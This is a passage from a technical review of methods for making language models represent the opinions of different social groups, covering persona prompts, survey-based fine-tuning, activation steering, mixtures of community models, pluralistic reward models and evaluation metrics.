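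Every model's answers also varied less than those of real group members on nearly every measure. Answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to fall into only three of the researchers' five categories. When asked what it is like to be non-binary, the models often wrote about people ignoring one's pronouns, as if all non-binary people used the same ones. One participant explained that they used both "he" and "they".

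Wang and colleagues attribute the lack of variety in models' answers to the pretraining objective, which rewards likely text. That can't be the whole explanation, because a model does best on this objective when it reproduces the frequencies in its training text, including those of rare answers. Post-training, which tends to narrow a model's answers, probably accounts for much of the rest. In OpinionQA, text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99 per cent of its probability on one option, and its answers resembled the most common views of liberals and moderates rather than the range of their views. Adding a group label to the prompt can change the model's most likely answer without restoring the probability of the others. More recent models still show too little variety on at least one task, though it doesn't involve opinions. *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) compared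 34 models with people on a word-fluency test, and no model matched the full range of human performance, nor did several models pooled together.

Wang and colleagues tried three remedies:

- **Names instead of labels.** A name such as Darnell Pierre appears next to text its owner wrote more often than the words "Black man" do. Names usually brought the answers for Black men and Black women closer to what members had written, though not all the way, and they helped less for White people. Names don't reveal impaired vision or a non-binary identity, so they can't help two of the groups that the models misportrayed most.
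- **A higher temperature.** This setting makes the choice of each token more random. At 1.4, GPT-4 wrote nonsense, and its answers were still less varied in meaning than people's.
- **Personas without demographics.** Some researchers use identity labels only to get a wider variety of ideas. For that purpose, short descriptions of someone's pets and favourite meals worked at least as well. Even star signs did well on one model.

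The last remedy also avoids implying, as a label does, that identity is what explains a person. Measures of accuracy don't capture this problem. For example, when playing a Black woman commenting on a friend's post, GPT-4 began with phrases like "Hey girl!"

### Putting real answers in the prompt

If a label leads the model to other people's descriptions of a group, one solution is to supply the group's own answers:

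> Members of a motorists' association answered these questions as follows. Lower the speed limit in the centre? Most said no. Build more car parks? Most said yes. Expand car-free streets? Most said

The model picks up the pattern from the examples, a process researchers call in-context learning. SPICA, one of the methods Wu and Bodhwani survey, works this way, using examples of preferences from particular groups. They point out that real answers can show where groups agree, whereas a label may lead the model to make every group distinct. Data on what Russians and Americans think about unmarried sex would have counted against the caricature. But the examples can contain only the questions the survey asked and the answers it allowed.

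In one condition of *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), Mahbub, Pei and Feng put a group's majority answers to some survey questions in the prompt and had Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, predict the majority answer to others. The model was right 71.2 per cent of the time for 13 countries in GlobalOpinionQA and 81.0 per cent for Democrats, Republicans and independents in OpinionQA. For the countries, this was roughly eight percentage points better than when the prompt only described the group.

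The score counts only the group's most common answer, so it can't detect flattening. A model that attributed the majority view to every Republican would get a perfect score.

### Inferring the answers instead

Surveys cost money, and many groups have no survey data. Mahbub and colleagues' main proposal is to have the model fill in the survey itself and keep the set of answers that fit together best. A person who opposes lower speed limits and wants more car parks probably also opposes car-free streets, and a model trained on enough text will have learned such connections.

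The search begins with random answers to a set of questions. The base model then computes how predictable each answer is from all the others, and the coherence of the set is roughly the total:

Σ log P(answer i | the group, question i, all the other questions and answers)

The algorithm changes answers to raise this total. It sometimes accepts a change that lowers the total, so that it doesn't get stuck with a mediocre set, but it does this less often as the search goes on. The researchers run the search from several random starts, then put the best set of answers, none of which came from members of the group, in the prompt of the instruction-tuned version of the model.

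Llama-3.1-70B did about as well with these inferred answers as with real ones. With the inferred answers, it scored 71.7 per cent on GlobalOpinionQA and 81.9 per cent on OpinionQA. The inferred answers also came close to real ones on two other tasks, predicting which of two replies a type of user would prefer and writing open-ended political answers. To test whether coherence was responsible, the researchers changed some of the inferred answers to make the set less coherent but just as accurate. Scores on both surveys fell by about eight points.

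The method brought no significant gain for Nigeria, Russia or American independents, and it made predictions for Brazil worse. Argyle and colleagues also had trouble with independents, who are hard to predict from one another's views. On three of the four tests, the smallest of the six models, OLMo-3-7B, did worse with the inferred answers than with a description alone.

For countries with poor results, Mahbub and colleagues fixed a few answers to match the survey, choosing the questions on which the model was least certain, and repeated the search. Fixing four such answers brought accuracy for Nigeria to 70 per cent, compared with 42 per cent when the four were chosen at random. This suggests that a little real data can improve accuracy substantially if the questions are well chosen, although the comparison used a single random seed.

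Mahbub and colleagues acknowledge that the inferred answers reflect patterns in text rather than what people intend. The method may therefore have the same problem that Wang and colleagues found with labels. It could even make the problem worse, because a search for coherence tends to remove the conflicting views that real people hold, and an outsider's stereotype of motorists may well be more coherent than motorists' own views.

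### Steering the activations

When a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every token, called activations. *VISPA* by Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) changes these directly. Suppose some texts express a value such as tradition and others reject it. The activations differ between the two sets, and the difference gives a direction v. While the model writes, the method adds a multiple of that direction to the activations h:

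h_new = h + λ · v

A larger λ pushes the text harder towards the value. In the default version, a small classifier sets λ for each input so that the push is no bigger than necessary.

VISPA uses a list of 31 values that includes security, fairness, honour and karma. For each question, it selects the six most relevant values and has the model write a separate comment for each, because pushing the model towards conflicting values at once makes the text unstable. A second model then summarises the comments, follows the one that fits a requested value, or combines them into a distribution of answers.

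Zheng and colleagues compared VISPA with *Ethos*, an earlier method that prompts a model with several personas. On a set of health dilemmas, they measured what share of the relevant values the final answer covered. VISPA covered more with five of the seven models that wrote the final answers. With LLaMA2-7B, for example, it covered 35.9 per cent, compared with 23.1 per cent for Ethos. Ethos covered more with both Qwen2.5 models, by 44.3 to 36.5 per cent in the smaller one. On general questions, the two methods followed a requested value almost equally well, but VISPA came closer to the distribution of people's answers.

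Steering of this kind doesn't use information about any particular group. To represent the motorists' association, someone would first have to find out which values its members hold and how strongly, which a survey can measure. Steering also requires access to the model's activations, which companies that sell closed models don't normally provide, although a closed model can still do the summarising.

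### Why use prompts at all?

Despite these results, prompts have practical advantages. They are cheap. Argyle and colleagues spent $29 on GPT-3 for their whole study of word lists. An operator can correct a prompt in minutes, and a user who dislikes the result can ask for another perspective. Anyone who sees the prompt can also object to it. If the motorists' association learns that a council's assistant represents motorists with two sentences about loving cars, it can complain and suggest better sentences.

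A prompt such as "answer as a Russian would" doesn't show what the model associates with Russians. If the prompt instead includes real answers from members of the group, members can check whether those examples are accurate and whether something important is missing. They still can't see what the model will infer about questions the examples don't cover.

Whether the errors are tolerable depends on how the model is used. Wang and colleagues accept personas more readily when they supplement people, as in a pilot study, than when they replace them. A researcher who tests a questionnaire on a prompted model will find many of the model's mistakes once real people answer, but a council that consults the model instead of the motorists may never find them. For groups that want their preferences to persist regardless of the prompt, Wu and Bodhwani consider training more durable than prompting.

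## How are models trained on the preferences of one or several groups?

Training puts a group's preferences into the model's parameters, so an operator no longer has to describe the group in every prompt. But mistakes in training are harder to correct than mistakes in a prompt. If a model has learned from misleading data, its developers have to find better data and train it again. The data may be members' writing, their survey answers, or their ratings of a model's replies.

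### What the data can express

Community text, such as posts on a motoring forum, is plentiful and covers subjects that surveys leave out. However, it overrepresents people who post often, and some groups hardly appear online. For these reasons Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, prefer surveys. Pollsters choose and weight respondents so that the results represent a population, and they record traits such as age and party, which link each opinion to a group.

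Rated conversations, in which participants score a model's replies or choose between them, are closer to what an assistant does. Wu and Bodhwani explain that PRISM, a dataset Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, links each participant's feedback on particular exchanges to a profile of that person. Developers can therefore separate one group's feedback from another's.

Participants can't choose a view that none of the replies expresses. Suppose members of the motorists' association compare two replies that both recommend expanding car-free streets, one curtly and one politely, and they pick the polite one. The reward model learns that motorists like politeness, but the data doesn't record their opposition to expansion. Recruiting more motorists would not help, because they would be choosing between the same two replies.

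This is a practical problem because the candidate replies usually come from models, and post-trained models tend to repeat themselves. According to *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in their work on the Community Alignment dataset that 21 leading models of the time varied significantly less in their preferences than about 15,000 people in five countries. Zhang and colleagues propose sampling the candidates in ways that make them differ more. In their own study, Ali and colleagues had a model answer each prompt with no instruction, as a Republican voter, as a believer in patriarchy, with empathy, and with a focus on equality.

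### Training on what a community writes

One way to build a model for a single group is to continue pretraining on the group's own text. An early example is CommunityLM, which Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues published in 2022 to study partisan worldviews. The objective is the usual one of predicting the next token, but the text now comes from a single community. Training minimises

−Σ log P(token | the tokens before it)

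over the community's posts or articles. Researchers can then ask the resulting model a question and treat its continuation as what a member might write.

*Modular Pluralism* (2024) uses six such models, each a fine-tuned copy of Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion parameters. The developers trained three on news and three on social media posts. In each set, they trained one model on left-leaning text, one on centrist text and one on right-leaning text.

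Unlike putting a group label in a prompt, this method trains the model on text by the community as well as text about it. But people don't write down everything they think, and they often write to provoke or amuse. The writers' views may also differ from the group's. For example, readers of a left-leaning newspaper may disagree with the journalists who write its articles.

### Fitting survey answers

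Suh and colleagues train on survey results directly. They assembled SubPOP, a dataset of 3,362 questions and about 70,000 pairs, each of which links an American group to its distribution of answers on one question. For training, they used 3,229 questions from Pew polls and left out the polls that OpinionQA draws on. Training proceeds as follows:

1. The prompt describes a group and asks a question with lettered answers.
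2. The model assigns a probability to each letter.
3. A loss measures how far these probabilities are from the shares in the survey.
4. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss, then moves on to other groups and questions.

The loss is the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence:

L(θ) = E_{q,g} [ Σ_a P_H(a | q, g) · log( P_H(a | q, g) / P_θ(a | q, g) ) ]

Here P_H(a | q, g) is the share of group g that gave answer a to question q, P_θ is the model's probability for that answer, and E_{q,g} is the average over questions and groups. Suppose 50 per cent of a group choose broad expansion of car-free streets, 30 per cent choose exemptions and 20 per cent choose no change, while the model gives these answers probabilities of 90, 8 and 2 per cent. The loss for this question is 0.56, and it reaches zero only when the model's probabilities match the group's shares. The loss grows without limit as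 the model's probability for an answer that people give approaches zero, whereas total variation distance can stay small.

If developers trained only on the group's most common answer, the loss would be lowest when the model put all its probability on broad expansion. A third option, which Zhao and colleagues used in 2023, is to repeat each question in proportion to its answers. In the example, the training data would contain five copies with the first answer, three with the second and two with the third. This has the same optimum as fitting the shares, because the average prediction loss on the copies differs from the divergence only by a constant that doesn't depend on the model.

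Suh and colleagues tested the trained models on the 22 groups and roughly 500 contentious OpinionQA questions that earlier work on prompting had used. They also used 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance between the models' answers and the groups' answers, so lower is better.

| Method | OpinionQA | General Social Survey |
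|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every answer | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Llama-2-7B, best prompt | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| Llama-3-70B, best prompt | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned | 0.106 | 0.121 |
| Llama-3-70B, fine-tuned | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| New sample drawn from the same respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

The small model did hardly better than a uniform guess when prompted, but after fine-tuning it beat a prompted model ten times its size. Fine-tuning improved Llama-3-70B by 32 per cent on OpinionQA and 40 per cent on the General Social Survey, although its error was still about three times what sampling alone would produce. Suh and colleagues also added the results of five similar questions to the prompt. With these examples, Llama-3-70B had a distance of 0.166 on OpinionQA, which was worse than when the prompt described the group without examples. They report that the gains from fine-tuning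 extend to groups that were absent from the training data.

### How much of the gain is about the group?

An average over 22 groups can improve because the model has learned what distinguishes the groups, or because it has learned how survey respondents in general are distributed across a set of answers.

*Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, by Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), includes a control that helps to separate the two. The researchers used essentially the same loss to fine-tune seven models on 46 countries and 150 questions from the World Values Survey, then tested them on new questions, new countries and both together. In the control, they replaced the country in each test prompt with a randomly chosen one.

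Their main score is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so 1 is a perfect match. The instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B averaged 0.613 with prompting alone and 0.823 after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model still scored 0.786 when given the wrong country's name, so more than four fifths of the gain did not depend on having the right country. For the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna, about half of the gain did not depend on it.

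Countries resemble one another on many questions, so a model can do fairly well even when it is given the wrong country's name. But Cao and colleagues found that every model, fine-tuned or not, predicted smaller differences between countries than the surveys show. They advise against using even specialised models to simulate surveys for now.

The Llama and Vicuna models did worse on new questions than on new countries. On eight African countries absent from training, the fine-tuned Llama-3-8B scored 0.881 on questions it had seen in training and 0.783 on new ones. This is a drawback for survey researchers, who mostly want a model to predict answers to questions that haven't been asked yet.

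Jo's fine-tuning cut the average error from 0.22 to 0.13. Without fine-tuning, Jo also reduced the error to 0.17 by choosing one better temperature for all questions. Temperature doesn't change which answer a model predicts is most popular, so adjusting the model's confidence alone achieved more than half of the improvement from fine-tuning.

Jo also fine-tuned the model on one topic at a time and tested it on seven others. With one exception, training on any topic improved the match on every other topic. Some of the largest gains were on trust in institutions, after training on questions about COVID-19 or politics. Jo attributes the improvements to links between the topics, which is plausible for the largest gains. Much of the rest could be because the model became less overconfident in general.

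Training on opinions can damage other abilities. After the survey training, Jo's model did worse on most subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Jo suspects that learning to spread probability over lettered answers made the model less confident on questions with only one correct answer.

A second model learned from the game show *Family Feud*, in which contestants guess how 100 people answered questions such as what people read besides books. It improved on MMLU but became worse at telling stories and jokes. It left about a third of its stories unfinished and often gave a joke's opening question without the punchline. Both models were copies of the same small model, so larger ones may behave differently. Still, the results suggest that developers who train a model on a group's answers should also test its other abilities afterwards.

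### Learning a new group from a few answers

The motorists' association may have polled its members on only five questions, too few to fine-tune a model on. Zhao and colleagues proposed Group Preference Optimization in 2023 for such cases. Suh and colleagues describe it as a meta-learning framework that predicts a new group's opinions from a few examples.

In meta-learning of this kind, each training round uses one of many groups whose answers are already known. The model receives some of that group's answers and has to predict others that the developers have held back. The loss is

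−Σ log P(held-back answer | its question, the group's example answers)

and training reduces it over many groups and many choices of examples. The model thereby gets practice at working out a group's views from a few answers. When the association arrives with its five results, the developers supply them as examples, and no further training is necessary.

Putting real answers in a prompt also relies on examples, but an ordinary model has not been specially trained to use them for this purpose. SubPOP's approach needs only a description of a new group, so it can be used for one that nobody has surveyed, but the model must rely on what it has learned about similar descriptions. Five real answers can correct a stereotype, but only if they concern something on which the stereotype is wrong. If motorists and taxi drivers gave the same five answers, a model that saw nothing else would predict the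 same views for both on every other question.

### A main model with a pool of community models

A city council might want a system that represents several groups at once. *Modular Pluralism* keeps the groups in separate small models, which write comments for a larger main model to use. The main model needs no further training, so it can be a closed commercial one. The way it uses the comments depends on the kind of pluralism the operator wants:

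- For Overton pluralism, every community model comments on the question, and the main model combines the comments into one reply.
- For steerable pluralism, the main model picks the comment that best reflects the requested perspective and bases its reply on that.
- For distributional pluralism, the main model computes a distribution of answers for each comment separately. The system then takes a weighted average of these distributions, for which it needs access to the main model's token probabilities.

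On questions from GlobalOpinionQA, the post-trained version of ChatGPT had an average Jensen–Shannon distance of 0.435 from countries' answers. Telling it to reflect diverse values reduced the distance to 0.390, and using the six community models reduced it to 0.316. Much of the community models' training text came from the United States, and the gains reflected this, averaging 25.8 per cent for the United States and 9.3 per cent for Nigeria. When the main model was the base version of LLaMA2-13B, using the community models made the match with Nigeria slightly worse.

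An operator can respond to such a gap by adding another community model. The system's developers trained one on descriptions of African cultural norms, and adding it reduced the distance for Nigeria and Kenya by 6.7 per cent on average. An equivalent model for Asia reduced the distance for Japan and India by 5.2 per cent. Results for unrelated countries stayed about the same.

The main model can still leave out what the community models contribute. In the test of Overton pluralism, only 51.2 per cent of the community models' comments were recognisable in the final replies. About a third of the sentences in the replies matched none of the comments, so the main model presumably added them itself.

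When Suh and colleagues ran the system on OpinionQA, they measured an average Wasserstein distance of 0.285 from the groups' answers, worse than the 0.178 for a uniform guess. The system's developers had reported an improvement on the same dataset, but they measured how often the system's most likely answer was also the group's most common one. With ChatGPT as the main model, this rose from 53.1 to 56.4 per cent. That measure can't detect flattening, and the system probably put too much probability on one answer.

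Jo's more basic objection is that the method assumes each community model represents its population well, which is a strong assumption and hard to test. If the model of motorists is a caricature, the council's system will contain the same caricature.

### How to weight the components

When a system combines distributions from several components, it usually computes a mixture:

P_M(y | x) = Σ_k α_k(x) · P_k(y | x), with α_k(x) ≥ 0 and Σ_k α_k(x) = 1

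where P_k is the distribution of component k and α_k is its weight. Equal weights may seem the fairest choice when there is no reason to favour anyone, but they make the result depend on how the developer divided people up.

Suppose the council's system has one component each for motorists, cyclists and shopkeepers, which support car-free streets with probabilities of 20, 80 and 50 per cent respectively. With equal weights, overall support is 50 per cent. The developer then splits the motorists' component into one for commuters and one for taxi drivers, each with the same 20 per cent probability of support. Each of the four components now has a weight of one quarter, so motorists count for half of the total, twice as much as cyclists. Overall support falls to 42.5 per cent, although no group's views have changed.

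If K components have equal weight and one view is split into two components, that view's total weight rises from 1/K to 2/(K + 1), while the weight of every other component falls to 1/(K + 1). The view then has twice the weight of each other component, although its share of the total grows by less than a factor of two. Near-duplicate answers cause a similar problem in RLHF, where they can change which answer a reward model ranks first.

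Weights based on population shares avoid this. If motorists are 40 per cent of residents, their components, such as commuters and taxi drivers, share 40 per cent of the weight however many there are. But Wu and Bodhwani point out that this requires components that divide the population without overlap. A taxi driver who cycles at weekends belongs to two groups. *Modular Pluralism* has the same problem with its six models. It suggests weights such as the proportions of registered Democrats, Republicans and independents, but these would not determine how to divide the Democrats' weight between the left-leaning news and left-leaning social media models.

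To protect a small group, some developers may give it more weight than its share of the population. Others may train for the benefit of whichever group is worst off. But no choice of weights can add a view that is missing from every model in the mixture. If none of the models represents people with limited mobility, the mixture won't include their objections to the plan.

### Reward models that keep preferences apart

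The same idea can be applied to the reward model in RLHF. Instead of a single reward for everyone, developers can learn several functions r_k, each for one type of annotator, and predict a choice between two answers as

P(y ≻ z) = Σ_k α_k · σ(r_k(y) − r_k(z))

where α_k is the share of annotators of type k and σ converts a difference in reward into a probability. Suppose half of the annotators value y by 3 points more than z and the other half value it by 3 points less. The first half choose y about 95 per cent of the time and the second half about 5 per cent, so y wins half of all comparisons. A single reward function would score the two answers equally, as if nobody had a preference. Two functions can represent both groups.

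If the data record each annotator's group, developers can train each reward function on its own group's comparisons. Otherwise, they have to infer the groups from patterns in annotators' choices, which requires more than one choice from each annotator. PAL, one of the methods that Wu and Bodhwani survey, takes a broadly similar approach by representing differences in preferences within the reward model.

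Inferred types are hard to interpret. A component that predicts choices well may not match any social group. One type might consist of people who like short answers, for example. Wu and Bodhwani recommend checking whether the same components appear when researchers resample the data and whether they predict answers to new questions. They also want people to confirm any label such as "motorists", rather than researchers relying on a numerical separation.

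Another approach scores each answer on several qualities and lets users weight them. In *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (Guan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the reward for user u is

R_u(y) = Σ_i p_i(u) · r_i(y)

where r_i(y) is the answer's score on quality i, and p_i(u) is a number between −1 and 1 that expresses how much the user likes or dislikes that quality. Suppose one plan for the city centre scores 0.9 for car access and 0.3 for safety, and another scores 0.4 and 0.8. A motorist with weights of 1 and 0.2 gives the plans 0.96 and 0.56. A parent with weights of 0.2 and 1 gives them 0.48 and 0.88. Both use the same ratings of the plans and differ only in the weights.

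This works only if the list of qualities includes what people care about. Guan and colleagues add that the weights can change with the situation, since someone may want a professional tone for a technical question and sympathy in casual conversation. Most methods keep the weights constant. Keeping the rewards separate also only postpones the conflict between groups, because a single recommendation for everyone still requires a rule for combining the rewards.

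### Whose ratings, and what happens to disagreement

Ali and colleagues tested how much it matters which group supplies the ratings. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to read five replies each to prompts about gender. Participants rated every reply on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, giving 27,375 ratings in total. An average of about three people rated each reply, and their ratings differed in 85.3 per cent of cases.

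Some of the disagreement was between groups. The odds of a higher toxicity rating were 18 per cent lower for men than for women. For emotional awareness, the odds of a higher rating were 44 per cent higher for Black than for White participants and 27 per cent higher for conservatives than for liberals. The abstract gives 27.9 per cent for conservatives, but that is the figure for sensitivity. An 18 per cent difference in odds doesn't mean that men's ratings were 18 per cent lower.

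The researchers then fine-tuned seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters with DPO, using equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each comparison. GPT-4o mini scored their responses. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, than models trained on men's ratings. Training on liberals' instead of conservatives' ratings raised the score for emotional awareness by 0.049, and training on White instead of Black participants' ratings raised it by 0.046. Training on ratings of one quality had no significant effect on the other.

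These results show that a group's ratings measurably change a model, but not that the group would prefer that model. A language model judged the replies, and nobody asked women or conservatives which version they liked better. A lower score for emotional awareness may mean only that the standard GPT-4o mini applied is closer to that of White and liberal participants. Members of the same group also disagreed considerably. On a measure of agreement about toxicity where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, every group scored between 0.33 and 0.44.

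In several of the comparisons, technical choices made a larger difference than group membership. The table shows how much toxicity fell relative to the original models, on the same 0-to-1 scale.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All ratings, five-point scale | −0.242 |
| All ratings, three-point scale | −0.225 |
| All ratings, two-point scale | −0.198 |
| Average rating for each reply | −0.229 |
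| Majority rating for each reply | −0.158 |
| One randomly chosen rating for each reply | −0.146 |
| Only replies on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

The five-point scale reduced toxicity by 22 per cent more than the two-point scale. Keeping every rating reduced it by 53 per cent more than using only the majority rating. That difference, 0.084, is more than twice the difference between women's and men's ratings. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information and that discarding it makes models less safe.

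The amount of data explains part of this. Requiring full agreement excludes about 85 per cent of the replies, so that version had far less training data. The two-point version also had fewer ratings, because the researchers dropped the neutral ones. Comparing averages with majorities is more informative, since both methods combine each reply's ratings into one. Averaging did much better, perhaps because three people choosing among five options often have no majority. The researchers broke ties at random, and majority voting did hardly better than choosing one person's rating at random.

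Most participants probably want lower toxicity, so the experiment doesn't show that keeping all ratings gives a minority the answers it wants when groups want opposite things. When Ali and colleagues pooled training pairs for toxicity and emotional awareness, the combined model reduced toxicity by 0.159, compared with 0.243 for a model trained on toxicity alone. The combined model gained no significant advantage in emotional awareness.

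## How can one tell whether a group has been represented faithfully?

Almost any prompt or round of training changes a model's answers, and the change is easy to mistake for success. Testing whether the new answers represent a group better requires comparing both the old and new answers with the measured opinions of the group's members.

### Has the model moved towards the group?

Wu and Bodhwani express the improvement for a group g as

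Δ_g = D(P₀, P_H^g) − D(P_{s=g}, P_H^g)

Here P_H^g is the distribution of the group's own answers, P₀ is the model's distribution with no instruction about whom to represent, and P_{s=g} is its distribution when it represents the group. D is a measure of distance, such as total variation distance. The result is positive if the model's answers have moved closer to the group's and negative if they have moved away.

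A label can change a model's answers a lot and still leave them less like the group's. When Durmus and colleagues asked a model about sex between unmarried adults, the Russian label moved its share of "unacceptable" answers from 30 points below the Russian share to 43 points above it. If all the other answers count as a single answer, Δ is 0.30 − 0.43, or −0.13.

A positive result doesn't show that a group has been represented faithfully either. A model whose distance from the group falls from 0.6 to 0.5 has improved, but half of its probability is still misplaced.

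Wu and Bodhwani also want the improvement to hold when the prompt is reworded and to leave the model's unrelated abilities intact. Another of their checks uses questions on which groups agree. For example, if motorists and cyclists both want the city to repair potholes, a model that stops supporting repairs when it speaks for cyclists is showing a disagreement that doesn't exist.

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, found a stereotype of this sort in reading preferences, which seem remote from politics. They asked 346 people how likely they were to read various books. Democrats answered "very unlikely" 33 per cent of the time and "very likely" 12 per cent of the time. Five models simulating Democrats gave those answers an average of 13 and 25 per cent of the time. The gap shrank considerably when the prompt included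 the group's real answers about five similar books.

A model can match a group's answers without reproducing its reasons. Motorists might oppose car-free streets because they worry about deliveries, while the model attributes their opposition to a love of driving. Wu and Bodhwani therefore ask for separate evidence when a developer claims that a model reproduces the group's reasons.

### When the total is right and the groups are wrong

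A model that swaps the opinions of two equally large groups can still match their combined answers. In Wu and Bodhwani's example of this, the groups choose between option A and one alternative:

| | People who choose A | Model's probability of A | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Group 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Both together | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The errors cancel because the model understates support in one group by as much as it overstates support in the other. The example is hypothetical, so it shows that such a failure is possible but not how often it happens.

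An average of the groups' distances would reveal this failure, but it can hide others. Suppose a survey has 900 respondents from one group and 100 from another, and the model's distance is 0.05 from the larger group and 0.45 from the smaller. The average is 0.09 if every respondent counts equally and 0.25 if every group does, and both understate the model's distance from the smaller group. Wu and Bodhwani consider no average correct for every purpose and advise choosing one that fits the claim being made.

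Since even a small distance within one group can conceal a missing minority view, evaluators also have to check rare answers separately.

### Differences between groups

A model can also make groups too similar or too different. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, measure this for countries. For each question they average the countries' answer distributions, giving every country equal weight, and calculate how far each country is from that average. Their score is

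CDP = CD_model / CD_human

where CD is the mean Jensen–Shannon divergence from the average, over all countries and questions. A score of 100 per cent means that the countries differ as much in the model's answers as in people's. Lower scores indicate flattening between countries, and higher scores indicate caricature.

Ordinary measures of error barely detect this problem. When Chae and colleagues gave all six countries in a set of World Values Survey questions the same average answers, the error was only 9.3 per cent of language models' typical error. Someone could therefore erase every difference between the countries and still report a good match.

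They then tested four models with three kinds of prompt. These are the results for one of the models, Qwen3.5-27B, on the World Values Survey:

| Prompt | Average error for each country | CDP |
|---|---|---|
| Country only | 0.247 | 439 per cent |
| Country and a profile expanded from one line | 0.123 | 61 per cent |
| Country and a profile built from many listed traits | 0.085 | 27 per cent |

The prompt with the smallest error preserved about a quarter of the real differences. Results were similar for the other models and for a personality questionnaire. Naming only the country exaggerated differences to between 184 and 501 per cent of the human level, while the profiles built from many traits shrank them to between 14 and 59 per cent. Part of the shrinkage may have occurred because the researchers drew the traits in those profiles from the same list for every country.

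Chae and colleagues acknowledge that swapping two countries doesn't change their score. The model in Wu and Bodhwani's example would therefore score 100 per cent, although it is wrong about both groups. The score is useful only alongside the distance for each group.

### Groups too small to measure

Breaking survey results down by group soon leaves too few respondents in each group. If 1,000 randomly chosen people answer a question and half say yes, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 3 percentage points. If only 40 of them are women under 30 who drive to work, the margin for that group is about 15 points, so a model whose estimate for the group differs from the survey result by 10 points may still be exactly right.

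Good results for women and for people under 30 don't guarantee good results for women under 30, so combined identities need their own test. Wu and Bodhwani recommend reporting how many people are in each combination and how uncertain the estimate is. Researchers can also use partial pooling, which pulls a small group's estimate towards those of similar or larger groups. This reduces random error but assumes that the groups are alike, which may be what the researchers are trying to find out.

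Larger samples wouldn't remove every uncertainty. Wu and Bodhwani point out that people's answers also depend on how the question is worded and how the answer options are ordered, and that translation can create apparent differences between countries.

### How to read the model's answers

The model's distribution of answers is uncertain too. Meister and colleagues compared three ways of finding it: reading the probabilities the model assigns to the answer letters, asking it to write a sequence of 30 simulated answers, and asking it to state percentages. They tested five models on American political questions, questions from international surveys and the questions about books.

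GPT-4's average total variation distance from the groups was 0.229 when it stated percentages, 0.278 when it wrote sequences of answers and 0.550 when the researchers read its probabilities. A uniform guess scored 0.363. Among the 16 combinations of model and method, GPT-4 ranked second when it stated percentages and last when its probabilities were read. Those probabilities were too concentrated on one or two answers, and adjusting the temperature reduced their distance to 0.273. Even 30 answers drawn from the true distribution would be off by 0.115 on average, which limits how accurate the sequences can be.

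Meister and colleagues also asked people to estimate how the groups had answered the American and book questions. GPT-4's percentages were closer to the groups' actual answers (a distance of 0.204) than people's estimates were (0.250). The researchers didn't find this encouraging, because people are poor judges of what their political opponents think and nobody would base a survey on such guesses.

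These models are old, but Jang and colleagues found in 2026 that the gap between stating a distribution and sampling from it has persisted. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) uses stated percentages because of this gap, which suits a study of what a model can estimate. An assistant that writes in the group's name should instead be tested on the replies it gives.

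### Asking people whether an answer represents them

Survey distributions don't help much with Overton pluralism, where one reply should present several views. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, built a test called OvertonBench that asks people directly. For a question x with a set of reasonable views W(x), a model's coverage is

Coverage(M, x) = (number of views in W(x) that the reply represents) / |W(x)|

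The researchers recruited 1,208 Americans who resembled the population in age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each participant worked through three of 60 questions in these steps:

1. They wrote a short statement of their own view.
2. They rated replies from eight models for how well each represented that view, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully).
3. They voted on at least ten statements by other participants.

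An algorithm then grouped people who had voted alike. A reply covers a group's view if the group's average rating is at least 4.

On a question about gun control, this produced six views. A reply that covered only two of them, that laws should be stricter (held by 61 per cent) and a mixed position (held by 5 per cent), would score 2/6, or 0.33. The researchers also calculate a score weighted by support, which would be 0.66 for the same reply.

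Adjusted for differences between questions, the models' average coverage ranged from 0.350 for Google's Gemma 3-27B to 0.417 for DeepSeek V3. Coverage reached only 0.687 even when a view counted as covered if any of the eight models represented it. On the weighted version, replies that always satisfied only the largest group would have scored 0.524, and every model except DeepSeek V3 scored lower. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that an average of 4 is harder to reach in a large group because its members disagree about whether a reply represents them.

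The models' ranking depended on which questions were asked. OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest coverage on 15 politically charged questions and was significantly below average on the other 45, while DeepSeek V3 did the reverse. Poole-Dayan and colleagues had ranked o4-mini first in an earlier version with 100 participants and 30 questions. All eight models have since been superseded, so the method will stay useful longer than the scores.

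Coverage can also conflict with apparent neutrality, since a bland reply may offend nobody but leave out most views. Among seven models, those with higher coverage tended to seem more politically slanted to people in another study. The correlation between coverage and perceived neutrality was −0.41, but with so few models it could easily be due to chance.

Human ratings are expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro predict them for the political questions. They report an average rank correlation of 0.88 with the human results, but this figure is flattering because each comparison replaced the human ratings of only one model and kept the human scores for the other seven. Ranking all eight models by their predicted scores gives a correlation of only about 0.26 with the human ranking. For instance, Gemini's predictions put Claude 3.7 Sonnet first, although it came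 seventh in the human ranking. The human scores are close together, so small errors change the order, but a developer who used the predictions to choose the most pluralistic model could still easily choose wrongly.

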